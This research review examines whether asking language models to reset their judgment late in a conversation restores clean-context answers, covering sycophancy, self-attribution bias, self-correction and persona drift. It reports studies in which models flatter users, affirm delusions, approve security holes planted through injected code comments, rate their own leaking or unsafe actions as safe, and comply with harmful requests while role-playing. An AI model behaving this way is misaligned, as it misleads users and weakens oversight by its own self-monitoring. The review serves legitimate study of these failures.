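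Errors can also cancel across cases, as they did for the invented business plans. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without an instruction. When it had to answer as if it didn't know their gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95. Qwen shifted in the opposite direction in the same case, favouring women by 0.22 without an instruction and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. Reversals like these can shrink the average difference between groups without improving the individual decisions.

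A lender worried about unequal treatment would care about the gap between groups and might accept an instruction that closes it. The café owner has only one plan and wants to know what the model would have thought of it without the conversation, so the relevant measure is the distance, which got worse.

Part of that distance may come from the wording of the instructions. Christian and Mazor appear to have compared every condition with the same set of blinded answers, which the models gave without these instructions. If asking "what would you have decided if you didn't know" pushes a model towards yes even when there is nothing to disregard, this comparison counts the shift as error. Giving the same instructions with the redacted cases would separate the two effects. The experimenters also prefilled the opening words of Qwen's answers, and these words differed between some of the instructions.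 This matters little to a user, who can't send a reset request without its wording, but it affects whether the results show that the models failed to disregard the details or that they reacted to the request itself.

### Requests not to take the user's side

The second experiment used the sixty disputes already described, over things such as washing-up, inheritance and an overhanging tree. Every prompt contained both parties' full accounts. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so a model that judged by content would back the same party whichever one the user claimed to be.

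Both models favored the user's position. GPT-4.1 preferred it by 9.34 logits, which multiplies that position's odds by about 11,000, and Qwen preferred it by 16.10 logits. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its preference to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, closing roughly 30% to 70% of the average gap. Qwen's preference stayed above 11 logits under every instruction.

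GPT-4.1 overcorrected when asked not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour "just because I'm the one asking", which is the request most people would think of first. It leaned 5.94 logits against the user's side, which divides that side's odds by about 380.

Both models are old by now, and both had to answer in one word, with no room to reason. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a sentence suggesting that the answer was yes or that it was no. The sentence contained no evidence and varied only in form and confidence, from "it might be the case" to "it is certainly the case". Their score is a logarithm to base 10:

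S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no) ]

A very small constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes to 60% of the questions when the user leans towards yes and to 30% when the user leans towards no, S is 0.30. A score of zero means the suggestion doesn't change how often the model says yes, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

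Adding "Do not be sycophantic" and an instruction not to let the user's premise influence the answer reduced the sycophancy scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, though not reliably to zero. But it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku 4.5 more inclined to disagree. The instruction helped least when the user expressed certainty, which is when the models were most sycophantic without it.

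Neutrality instructions can fail even when the bias has nothing to do with the user. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. With one line in its system instructions identifying it as Gemini, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its own name with good words and GPT's with bad ones in about 99% of cases. When the line identified it as GPT instead, the rate fell to 56%, close to chance.

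Lehr and colleagues told the model to be neutral and unbiased to test whether it was only playing the part it had been given. They reasoned that the instruction would give it a different part to play, and so should change its answers. Gemini's bias stayed the same, and so did the effect of the identity it had been assigned. An explicit request for neutrality therefore did not remove a bias that a single line of context had created. However, the task was pairing words, which is very different from judging a business plan, and there was no earlier conversation to disregard.

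A request can also be worded so broadly that it tells the model to discount evidence. One instruction that *TRUTH DECAY* places before a user's challenges is "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user." In the café conversation, that instruction would also apply to the budget, which the user supplied.

### How long a correction lasts

These experiments measure only the first answer after a request, but users usually carry on talking. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, used simulated users with delusional beliefs to study what happens next. The models correctly criticised the users' claims in isolation but affirmed them in conversation, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

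Luthra tried several corrections, including instructing the model at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own conduct partway through. Each time, the model pushed back explicitly but drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns, once the simulated user returned to the original theme.

The study is small, most of the interventions ran on a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the self-assessments are the model's own reports. Luthra's preferred explanation, which Luthra says is untested, is that the model keeps conditioning on its earlier validating replies, and one brief correction can't outweigh them. The explanation fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that replacing a model's earlier replies with bland acknowledgements brought it closer to its clean-context behaviour. But the simulated user also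 applied new pressure after each correction. A version in which the user changes the subject and later returns with a neutral question would show how much of the relapse comes from the history alone.

A developer could have the model stop and check before every reply instead of relying on one correction. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested this in 16-turn conversations with simulated users in growing distress. Some users also held a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot was sentient, and each of them was matched with a user who had the same distress but no delusion. In one condition, the model first assessed how distressed the user was, and the software inserted this assessment into the system instructions for the reply.

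In conversations without delusions, the check cut the odds of a more harmful rating to 0.36 times what they were without it. Under delusional framing, the statistical model multiplies that figure by 2.69, giving 0.97, so the check made practically no difference. The paper's abstract describes the check as backfiring, but on this measure it only stopped helping.

The models identified the distress but still replied as though the delusional premise were true. In the last four turns, when the users were talking about harming themselves or others, the models rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of the delusional turns. A model may therefore correctly describe what is wrong with a conversation and still give a reply shaped by it.

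Asking the model about the delusion itself worked better, provided the model also wrote itself a recommendation for how to respond. This was the only condition that significantly reduced how far the models confirmed delusions. But it depends on the model noticing the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. Having the model summarise the conversation before replying made it less likely to direct the user to help, perhaps because summarising repeated the user's beliefs.

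Aquilina and colleagues ran these checks on only four open models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns without the checks, so there was little to improve. The comparison between conditions is also imprecise, because the simulated user reacts to each reply and the conversations soon diverge. Aquilina and colleagues suggest replaying identical histories under each condition to measure the check's effect on a single reply.

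### Rewording the question

Some other changes to the prompt work better than a request for neutrality. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with statements that make the same claim. The café owner might ask whether the rent is realistic, or say "I'm convinced the rent is realistic". The work was done at the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose summary, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, reports results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, and "I believe" produced more of it than "the user believes".

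The researchers then turned statements into questions automatically. In one version, a separate model rewrote the statement as a question and passed only the question to the model that answered. In the other, the answering model did the rephrasing before it replied. Both versions reduced sycophancy considerably more than an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the version with a separate model reduced it most.

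That ordering makes sense, because the separate model removes the user's conviction from the context, which comes close to a clean prompt. The one-step version is more relevant to a reset request, since the original statement stays in the context and the model still does better. Whether this would carry over to a long conversation is unknown. All of the tests were single exchanges with synthetic prompts, and turning the latest message into a question would leave eighty earlier turns unchanged. The scores also depended heavily on which of two AI graders assigned them.

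Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a reasoning procedure than with their plain instruction. The model first states what the user's premise suggests, then what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. It then reasons from general knowledge, states what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption, and gives its final answer. They give the model ten worked examples of this procedure.

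Opus 4.6 improved most with this procedure. When users were certain, its score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. It had been saying yes about 25 times as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no, and afterwards it said yes about equally often. Llama 4 Scout, which the plain instruction had made worse, fell to 0.07 or less when users thought something probable or certain. The small model Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 when users were certain. Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37, saying yes less than half as often when the user was sure of yes as when the user was sure of no.

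With the procedure, Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the prompt included explicit evidence for or against a claim, so the procedure did not make it ignore everything. The worked examples all came from debate questions, but they also helped most of the models with moral conflicts and with choosing the better of two answers.

A score near zero is only limited evidence of independence, because the score compares answers under two opposite suggestions with each other, not with the answers in a clean context. A model that answers yes to half of the questions in a clean context and to 90% of them after either suggestion would score zero. The redacted rewrite looked successful for the same reason when Christian and Mazor measured only the differences between groups.

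### The same requests made to people

People also find it hard to answer as if they didn't know something. Someone who has heard the result of an election tends to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Christian and Mazor cite research in which the bias persisted even when experimenters told people to overcome it or paid them to pretend not to know. So language models are not alone in doing poorly when asked to answer "if you didn't know". But a model's user can check what it would have said by putting the question to a blinded copy, which a person can't do for their own judgment.

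A well-known experiment on people also compared asking for neutrality with giving a procedure. In a 1984 paper on "considering the opposite", the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study they disagree with and come away more convinced of their original view. Telling them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. The bias largely disappeared among participants who had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

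The second step of Bhalla and Gligorić's procedure closely resembles "consider the opposite", and the procedure as a whole had good results with models. The experiment can't show that this step was responsible, because the procedure also included the plain instruction not to be sycophantic, worked examples and a step that asks the model to ignore the user's assumption. It also let the models write out their reasoning, while models given only the plain instruction had to answer in a single word. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same room to reason and change only the sentence containing the second step.

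It would also have to take place at the end of a contaminated conversation, since Bhalla and Gligorić used single prompts. The café owner could ask what rating the plan would have received if they had spent the eighty turns doubting it. The model would then have to predict its own answer after a conversation that never happened, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen did worst when they had to predict what they would have answered without a detail they had just read.

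## Experiments that present the same work as the model's own or as someone else's

A model asked for a verdict late in a long conversation is often judging its own work. In the café example, the assistant helped draft the letter to the landlord, and the draft appears in the history as an assistant turn. Researchers can measure how this affects the verdict by keeping the work identical and changing only where it appears in the conversation. If a model rates the letter 8 when it is in an assistant turn and 5 when it is in a user's message, the quality of the letter can't explain the difference.

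*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts that early studies asked models to review answers they had just given, which did not work reliably without outside feedback. A model that misses its own mistake may not know it is a mistake, or it may be lenient toward its own work. Showing the model the same mistake both as its own work and as someone else's helps to distinguish these explanations.

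### One patch in three places

A model has *self-attribution bias* if it rates the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for this, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, mostly on coding-agent tasks. A model reads a report of a real software problem, writes a patch to fix it, and rates the patch on a ten-point scale in one of three formats. In the first, it writes the patch and the rating in the same turn. In the second, the patch is in a previous assistant turn, and the user asks for a rating. In the third, the patch appears in a user turn in a new context, as a proposal with no stated author.

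The researchers ran the software's own tests to check which patches worked. They then computed the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average, and the maximum of 1 means every working patch is rated above every failing one. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC. For example, if two working patches score 8 and 9 and two failing ones score 3 and 6, the AUROC is 1, and it stays at 1 if every score rises by a point. If only the failing patches' scores rise, to 5 and 8, it drops to 0.875.

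GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch appeared in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Out of 100 random pairs of one working and one failing patch, it would rank about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in the wrong order, respectively. Ratings rose most for failing patches when they were presented as GPT-5's own. Working patches may have had less room to rise because they scored higher to begin with, but the larger rise for failing patches still makes it harder to tell which patches to reject.

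The 0.99 is surprisingly high. A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, noticed that most judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings carried much information. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.99, although the 0.99 comes from comparing patches by a single model, while the reader compared averages across models.

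In another test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the code that posed as maintainers' instructions and asked for unsafe practices. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every patch had a security hole. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. Approvals rose most when the patch appeared in a previous turn, so neither format is always worse.

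In a simulated office where Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents by email, it sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals this large were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of a patch, and found no consistent change in the bias.

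In a new context, stating who wrote the patch had little effect either. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt called the patch the model's own, attributed it to another model or named no author. Asking the model to judge fairly or objectively also made little difference. The researchers varied these wordings only in new contexts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help a model that is rating a patch in its own turn, as it would be when a user sends a reset request.

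### Why ready-made examples miss the bias

A developer might try to test whether a model can check its own work by inserting good and bad patches as if the model had written them and looking at its ratings. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who saw that result might let the model approve its own patches, but its judgments of those patches would be worse than its judgments in the test.

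That comparison changes the judge as well as the author of the patches. But Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate the others' work, and the bias appeared mainly when a model judged its own. In a new context, models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'. The effect therefore differs from *self-preference*, the tendency to favour one's own outputs over other models'.

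On these coding tasks, the bias is strongest when the text has the assistant label and the model really produced it. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers, but they don't know how. Alternatively, a patch by a different model may contain choices the judge would not have made, which the judge can criticise even under the assistant label. A LessWrong commenter suggested a third explanation, that the steps leading up to the work matter as well as the work itself.

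The bias can also appear with material the model did not write. Models underestimated the risk of computer actions that the researchers had written for them, such as responding to scam emails. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, models that had been forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Results were mixed for ready-made essays about ethical dilemmas. In the paper's ranking, seven of the ten models became harsher on average when the essay was presented as theirs, including Gemma 3 27B, by 2.42 points.

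Multiple-choice answers give a model much less to recognise, since anyone's answer "B" looks the same. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put each of the four possible answers to a question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. Three of the four answers were wrong, and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them. Six open models were still, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's message, depending on how the researchers asked. The gap ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B. Moving the answer to the user's message brought the models' stated confidence closer to how often the answers were right.

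Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an *ownership bias*. The result suggests that the label alone can raise a model's confidence in a short answer, even though it had little effect on code written by another model. The contrast could also be due to differences in the models and tasks.

All of these conversations were short. Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple, and they did not study realistic work over many turns or what happens when software summarises a long transcript. They could test seriously harmful actions only to a limited extent. Only the patches in the correctness test had a right answer that a program could check. So for the other tests, the results show that ratings moved, but not how much less accurate they became.

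### The self-correction blind spot

A rating shows how a model grades a mistake, but not whether the model will fix it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the beginning of the model's reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

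B = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the placement makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the average was 64.5%. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes in harder mathematics. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

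| Where the error stands | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

In the last row, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so in most cases the models could already find the error. Adding "But" or "However" also reduced it, though by less.

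A user can't easily use this method, because "Wait" has to appear inside the model's own reply, and a user who types it sends a new message instead. Every item in the test also contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. That risk is real in models that double-check by habit. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22% to 35% of self-corrections by reasoning models began without an explicit sign of an error, and that these self-corrections often targeted steps that were already correct.

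Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used collections of example conversations, the writer almost never stops and changes course, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens of such changes. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from a collection written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Changing how a model represents the speaker also helps, even when the text stays the same. Tsui measured a model's internal activity when an error was its own and when it was the user's, and computed the average difference. Tsui then subtracted this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school maths problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the speaker's role explains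 at most part of the gap.

The two placements differ in more than the speaker. A user message such as "What is 1 + 1? The answer is 3" calls for a response, but when the same wrong answer ends the model's own reply, the reply looks finished and the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position.

Newer models did better, though not uniformly. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was its own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5% of errors in its own replies with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on.

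Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias, which seems to conflict with Tsui's result. But the tasks were different. Tsui's models were continuing an unfinished calculation that contained a planted error, close to the kind they had been trained to repair, while Khullar's were grading their own finished work. Judging a business plan at turn eighty looks more like grading finished work.

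Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui put three small models' real mistakes in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the rest, wherever the errors appeared. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models trained to repair artificial errors did not reliably repair their own. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds that the mistakes stronger models still make may be harder to correct. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did.

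### A rebuttal as a follow-up or side by side

Experiments suggest that models judge their own work leniently, yet the same models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether it matters where in the conversation the objection appears. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and kept both models' written reasoning. In the follow-up format, a model answers the question, and the user replies with the other model's full reasoning. In the side-by-side format, the same model sees the question and both answers in a single message and picks the better answer.

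The original answer was right in about half of the cases, and whenever it was wrong the challenge was right. The table shows how often a model switched to the challenger's answer, in percent:

| Model | Original right, follow-up | Original right, side by side | Original wrong, follow-up | Original wrong, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
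| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Average of eight models | 45.2 | 31.1 | 66.4 | 55.7 |

Seven of the eight models accepted the challenger's answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when the two answers appeared side by side, although the difference was not statistically clear for all seven. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. On average, the follow-up made models abandon more right answers but also correct more wrong ones. If half of the original answers were right, the models would end up correct about 61% of the time after a follow-up and 62% side by side. Placement therefore affected which answer the models chose much more than it affected their accuracy.

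The tone of the objection mattered even more. Models switched 84.5% of the time when the user simply wrote that the answer should be C, but only 24.1% of the time when a formally worded message presented the same answer for assessment. Neither message contained an argument, so the models gave the bare assertion far more weight than it deserved. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model open a new session and ask it to evaluate the disagreement. They tested only multiple-choice questions, with scripted objections in place of real users.

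### The model's own answer against outside advice

A model can therefore be too attached to its earlier answer and too quick to give it up. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both tendencies in one experiment, mainly with Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave it a second prompt, which either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Sometimes this prompt also included advice from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it could change its answer.

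Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched in 39.2% of cases with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. With the answer hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Supporting advice raised it by about the right amount.

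The condition without advice most resembles a reset request, because the model gets another chance to answer but no new evidence. GPT-4o, tested on a harder version of the task, changed 35.2% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 0.7% when it could. A second opinion that nearly always repeats the first gives the user very little new information. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were due to chance, and repeating an earlier answer isn't a mistake in itself. But seeing its earlier answer made Gemma more confident than the evidence warranted.

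Gemma did not simply copy the answer it was shown. On an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its first answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible.

In a further experiment, the second prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. The attachment disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a patch had little effect, but they tested this on patches in a user turn, where there was little bias to remove. In Kumaran's experiment, the answer apparently remained in the assistant's turn, and attributing it to another model cancelled the effect of that placement.

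A user could try the same thing in a long conversation by telling the model that another assistant wrote the earlier replies. However, Kumaran and colleagues tested this only on one-letter answers, and the claim may have less effect after eighty turns of the model's own prose.

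## Measurements of persona drift and of the return to the default assistant

A long conversation can change the character a model plays, as well as how strongly it favours particular answers. Developers train a chat model to behave as one character, a helpful and fairly cautious assistant. Researchers call it *persona drift* when a model's behaviour moves away from that character, or from another character someone has assigned to it, during a conversation. If drift raised the café plan's rating to 8, a message meant to bring back the default assistant might also bring back its judgment. For that to happen, the message would have to reverse the drift, and the judgment would have to return with the character.

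### A direction for the default assistant

As a network processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and some traits of a model's behaviour correspond roughly to directions in that space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model is from its default character.

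They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Each role came with five different instructions and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model filtered out responses that didn't take on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining responses, so that each role became a single point. They found the default assistant's point by asking the same questions without a role. The axis is the difference between two averages:

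a = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role points)

They measure a model's position by projecting its activations onto this direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high value means the model is close to its default character.

Two checks suggest that the direction is aptly named. First, the researchers computed the main dimension along which the roles differ, without using the assistant's point, and it ran in a similar direction. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. Second, they changed the activations directly. Qwen normally gave its real name when told to act as a debugger, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

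This direction may not be the only one that works. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and uses it only for measurement. A change inside the network can shift the reading just because it overlaps with the axis, so the paper estimates this effect from randomly chosen features and subtracts it.

### The latest message and the earlier position

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models through conversations with users simulated by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2. Each of four domains had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models drifted only slightly when they helped with coding or writing. They moved much further from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model simulated the user.

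To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the positions of the replies. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message and less on where the model was before.

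This is encouraging for a reset request. If a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on earlier turns, the right request could bring the model back at once, even after eighty turns.

If so, the wording of a reset request would matter a great deal. Requests for checklists, edits, technical explanations and practical instructions kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures moved them away, as did demands that the model reflect on its own workings, such as a complaint that it was still "performing" its constraints. A café owner who writes "stop performing and tell me what you really think" may be making a similar demand. Asking for a list of the plan's largest costs, each checked against the budget, is much closer to the practical requests. Lu and colleagues did not test reset requests, so this is an extrapolation.

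The regression also does not rule out an effect of the history, because it did not include the model's earlier position as a competing predictor. A message from the middle of a therapy-like conversation reveals what kind of conversation it came from, so it would predict the model's position well even if the preceding turns were causing the drift. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation before it. Separating the two influences requires putting the same last message after different histories.

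*Old Habits Die Hard* measures persistence in the replies themselves by adding two probabilities: that a sycophantic reply follows a sycophantic one, and that a non-sycophantic reply follows a non-sycophantic one. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the model never switches. When users suggested wrong answers, the sum averaged 1.14 for three open models, and was 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. When users suggested right answers, the figures were 1.33, 1.23 and 1.40 respectively. Persistence weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing. A request to rate the café again stays on the same topic, so it would not weaken persistence in this way.

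One of Lu and colleagues' case studies shows a model returning gradually to the default assistant. They told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading tips, then asked it a series of questions. Over several messages, requests for practical explanations brought its activations back into the assistant's usual range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests. It refused the next one, for help obtaining a fake passport, but only in half of the reruns.

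### Capping the drift

Instead of sending a message, a developer who controls the network can stop it from moving too far. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*. At selected layers of the network, it changes the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. The formula changes the activations only along v.

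The researchers set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on prompts that assign the model a character likely to go along with harmful requests. Without the cap, these prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few of the scores slightly.

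Those figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which chat product users don't have. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering. The four capability tests don't measure whether a model judges a plan the same way at the end of a long conversation as it would in a clean context, so they could miss an improvement or a decline in that consistency.

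### From an assigned role back to the assistant

Models also drift in the opposite direction, from an assigned role to the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat for over 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan, in others. The researchers copied each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each point.

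The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user asked for help with tasks. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those they gave without a role. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the role-players from the ordinary assistant. Larger models held their roles better but still lost some of the character. On one test of general instructions, answers in task-focused dialogues eventually got worse with or without a role, so returning to the default did not protect the models from other effects of a long conversation.

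The same account may explain drift in both directions. An instruction or a trained habit sets the model's character at the start, and the conversation then adds more cues. Requests for recipes and checklists resemble the exchanges developers use to train the assistant, so they may move a model with the character of a vampire or an insider trader towards the assistant. Confessions and questions about consciousness resemble other kinds of text, so they may move the model away from the assistant character. On this account, a conversation's content affects drift more than its length does.

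In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that a model's attention to its opening instructions weakens as more text accumulates after them. An obvious remedy is to repeat the instructions, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared several ways of doing this.

They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. At seven points in each conversation, four models acting as judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had almost stopped showing symptoms by the end. Here is how much each type of reminder slowed the decline:

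| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences asking the model to remember its role | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full role description again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instructions about the specific behaviour that had drifted | 87% | 18.9 |

The ranges cover reminders given at three fixed points and reminders given whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value. Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage, although it usually led to more reminders.

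The effect of the reminders also faded quickly. In the fixed schedule, scores changed little over the intervals that contained a reminder and fell by about five points over those that didn't. The software removed each reminder after the next reply, which may partly explain this.

The specific instructions worked best, but they needed information that the other reminders did not. A separate model received the student's current and starting scores on each of the 18 symptoms and wrote a correction for the differences. The judges then measured success on the same 18 symptoms. For the café plan, the equivalent would be telling the model that its rating had risen by four points and should come down again. Someone who knew that would already have the clean-context answer and wouldn't need to ask the model for it.

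### Default identity, same conversation

A model can return to its default identity without losing any of the conversation. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else and told its user that it couldn't message them on Discord, even though they were talking on Discord at the time. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software around the model, which sent the description of Paul as a system instruction on the first turn of a session but left it out on later turns. The earlier conversation with Paul was still in the context.

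Fraile Navarro tried to recreate the fault in 40 sessions in which the agent received 1 to 15 automated check-in messages before a human wrote to it. The agent failed in at least one of three ways in 37 sessions, for example by treating Paul as a third party. It never failed in 20 sessions where the description was present on every turn. One check-in message was enough to cause the problem, and additional messages did not make it more likely. Putting the description back restored the Paul persona in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

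The conversation could sometimes sustain the persona without the system instruction. When a human exchange full of references to Paul came before the test message, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions without the instruction. The human exchange differed from the check-ins in both content and source, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

A user's correction often made the agent sound normal again without restoring the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the system instruction. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring after the coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both identities, but the original scoring gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The study covers one model and one software setup.

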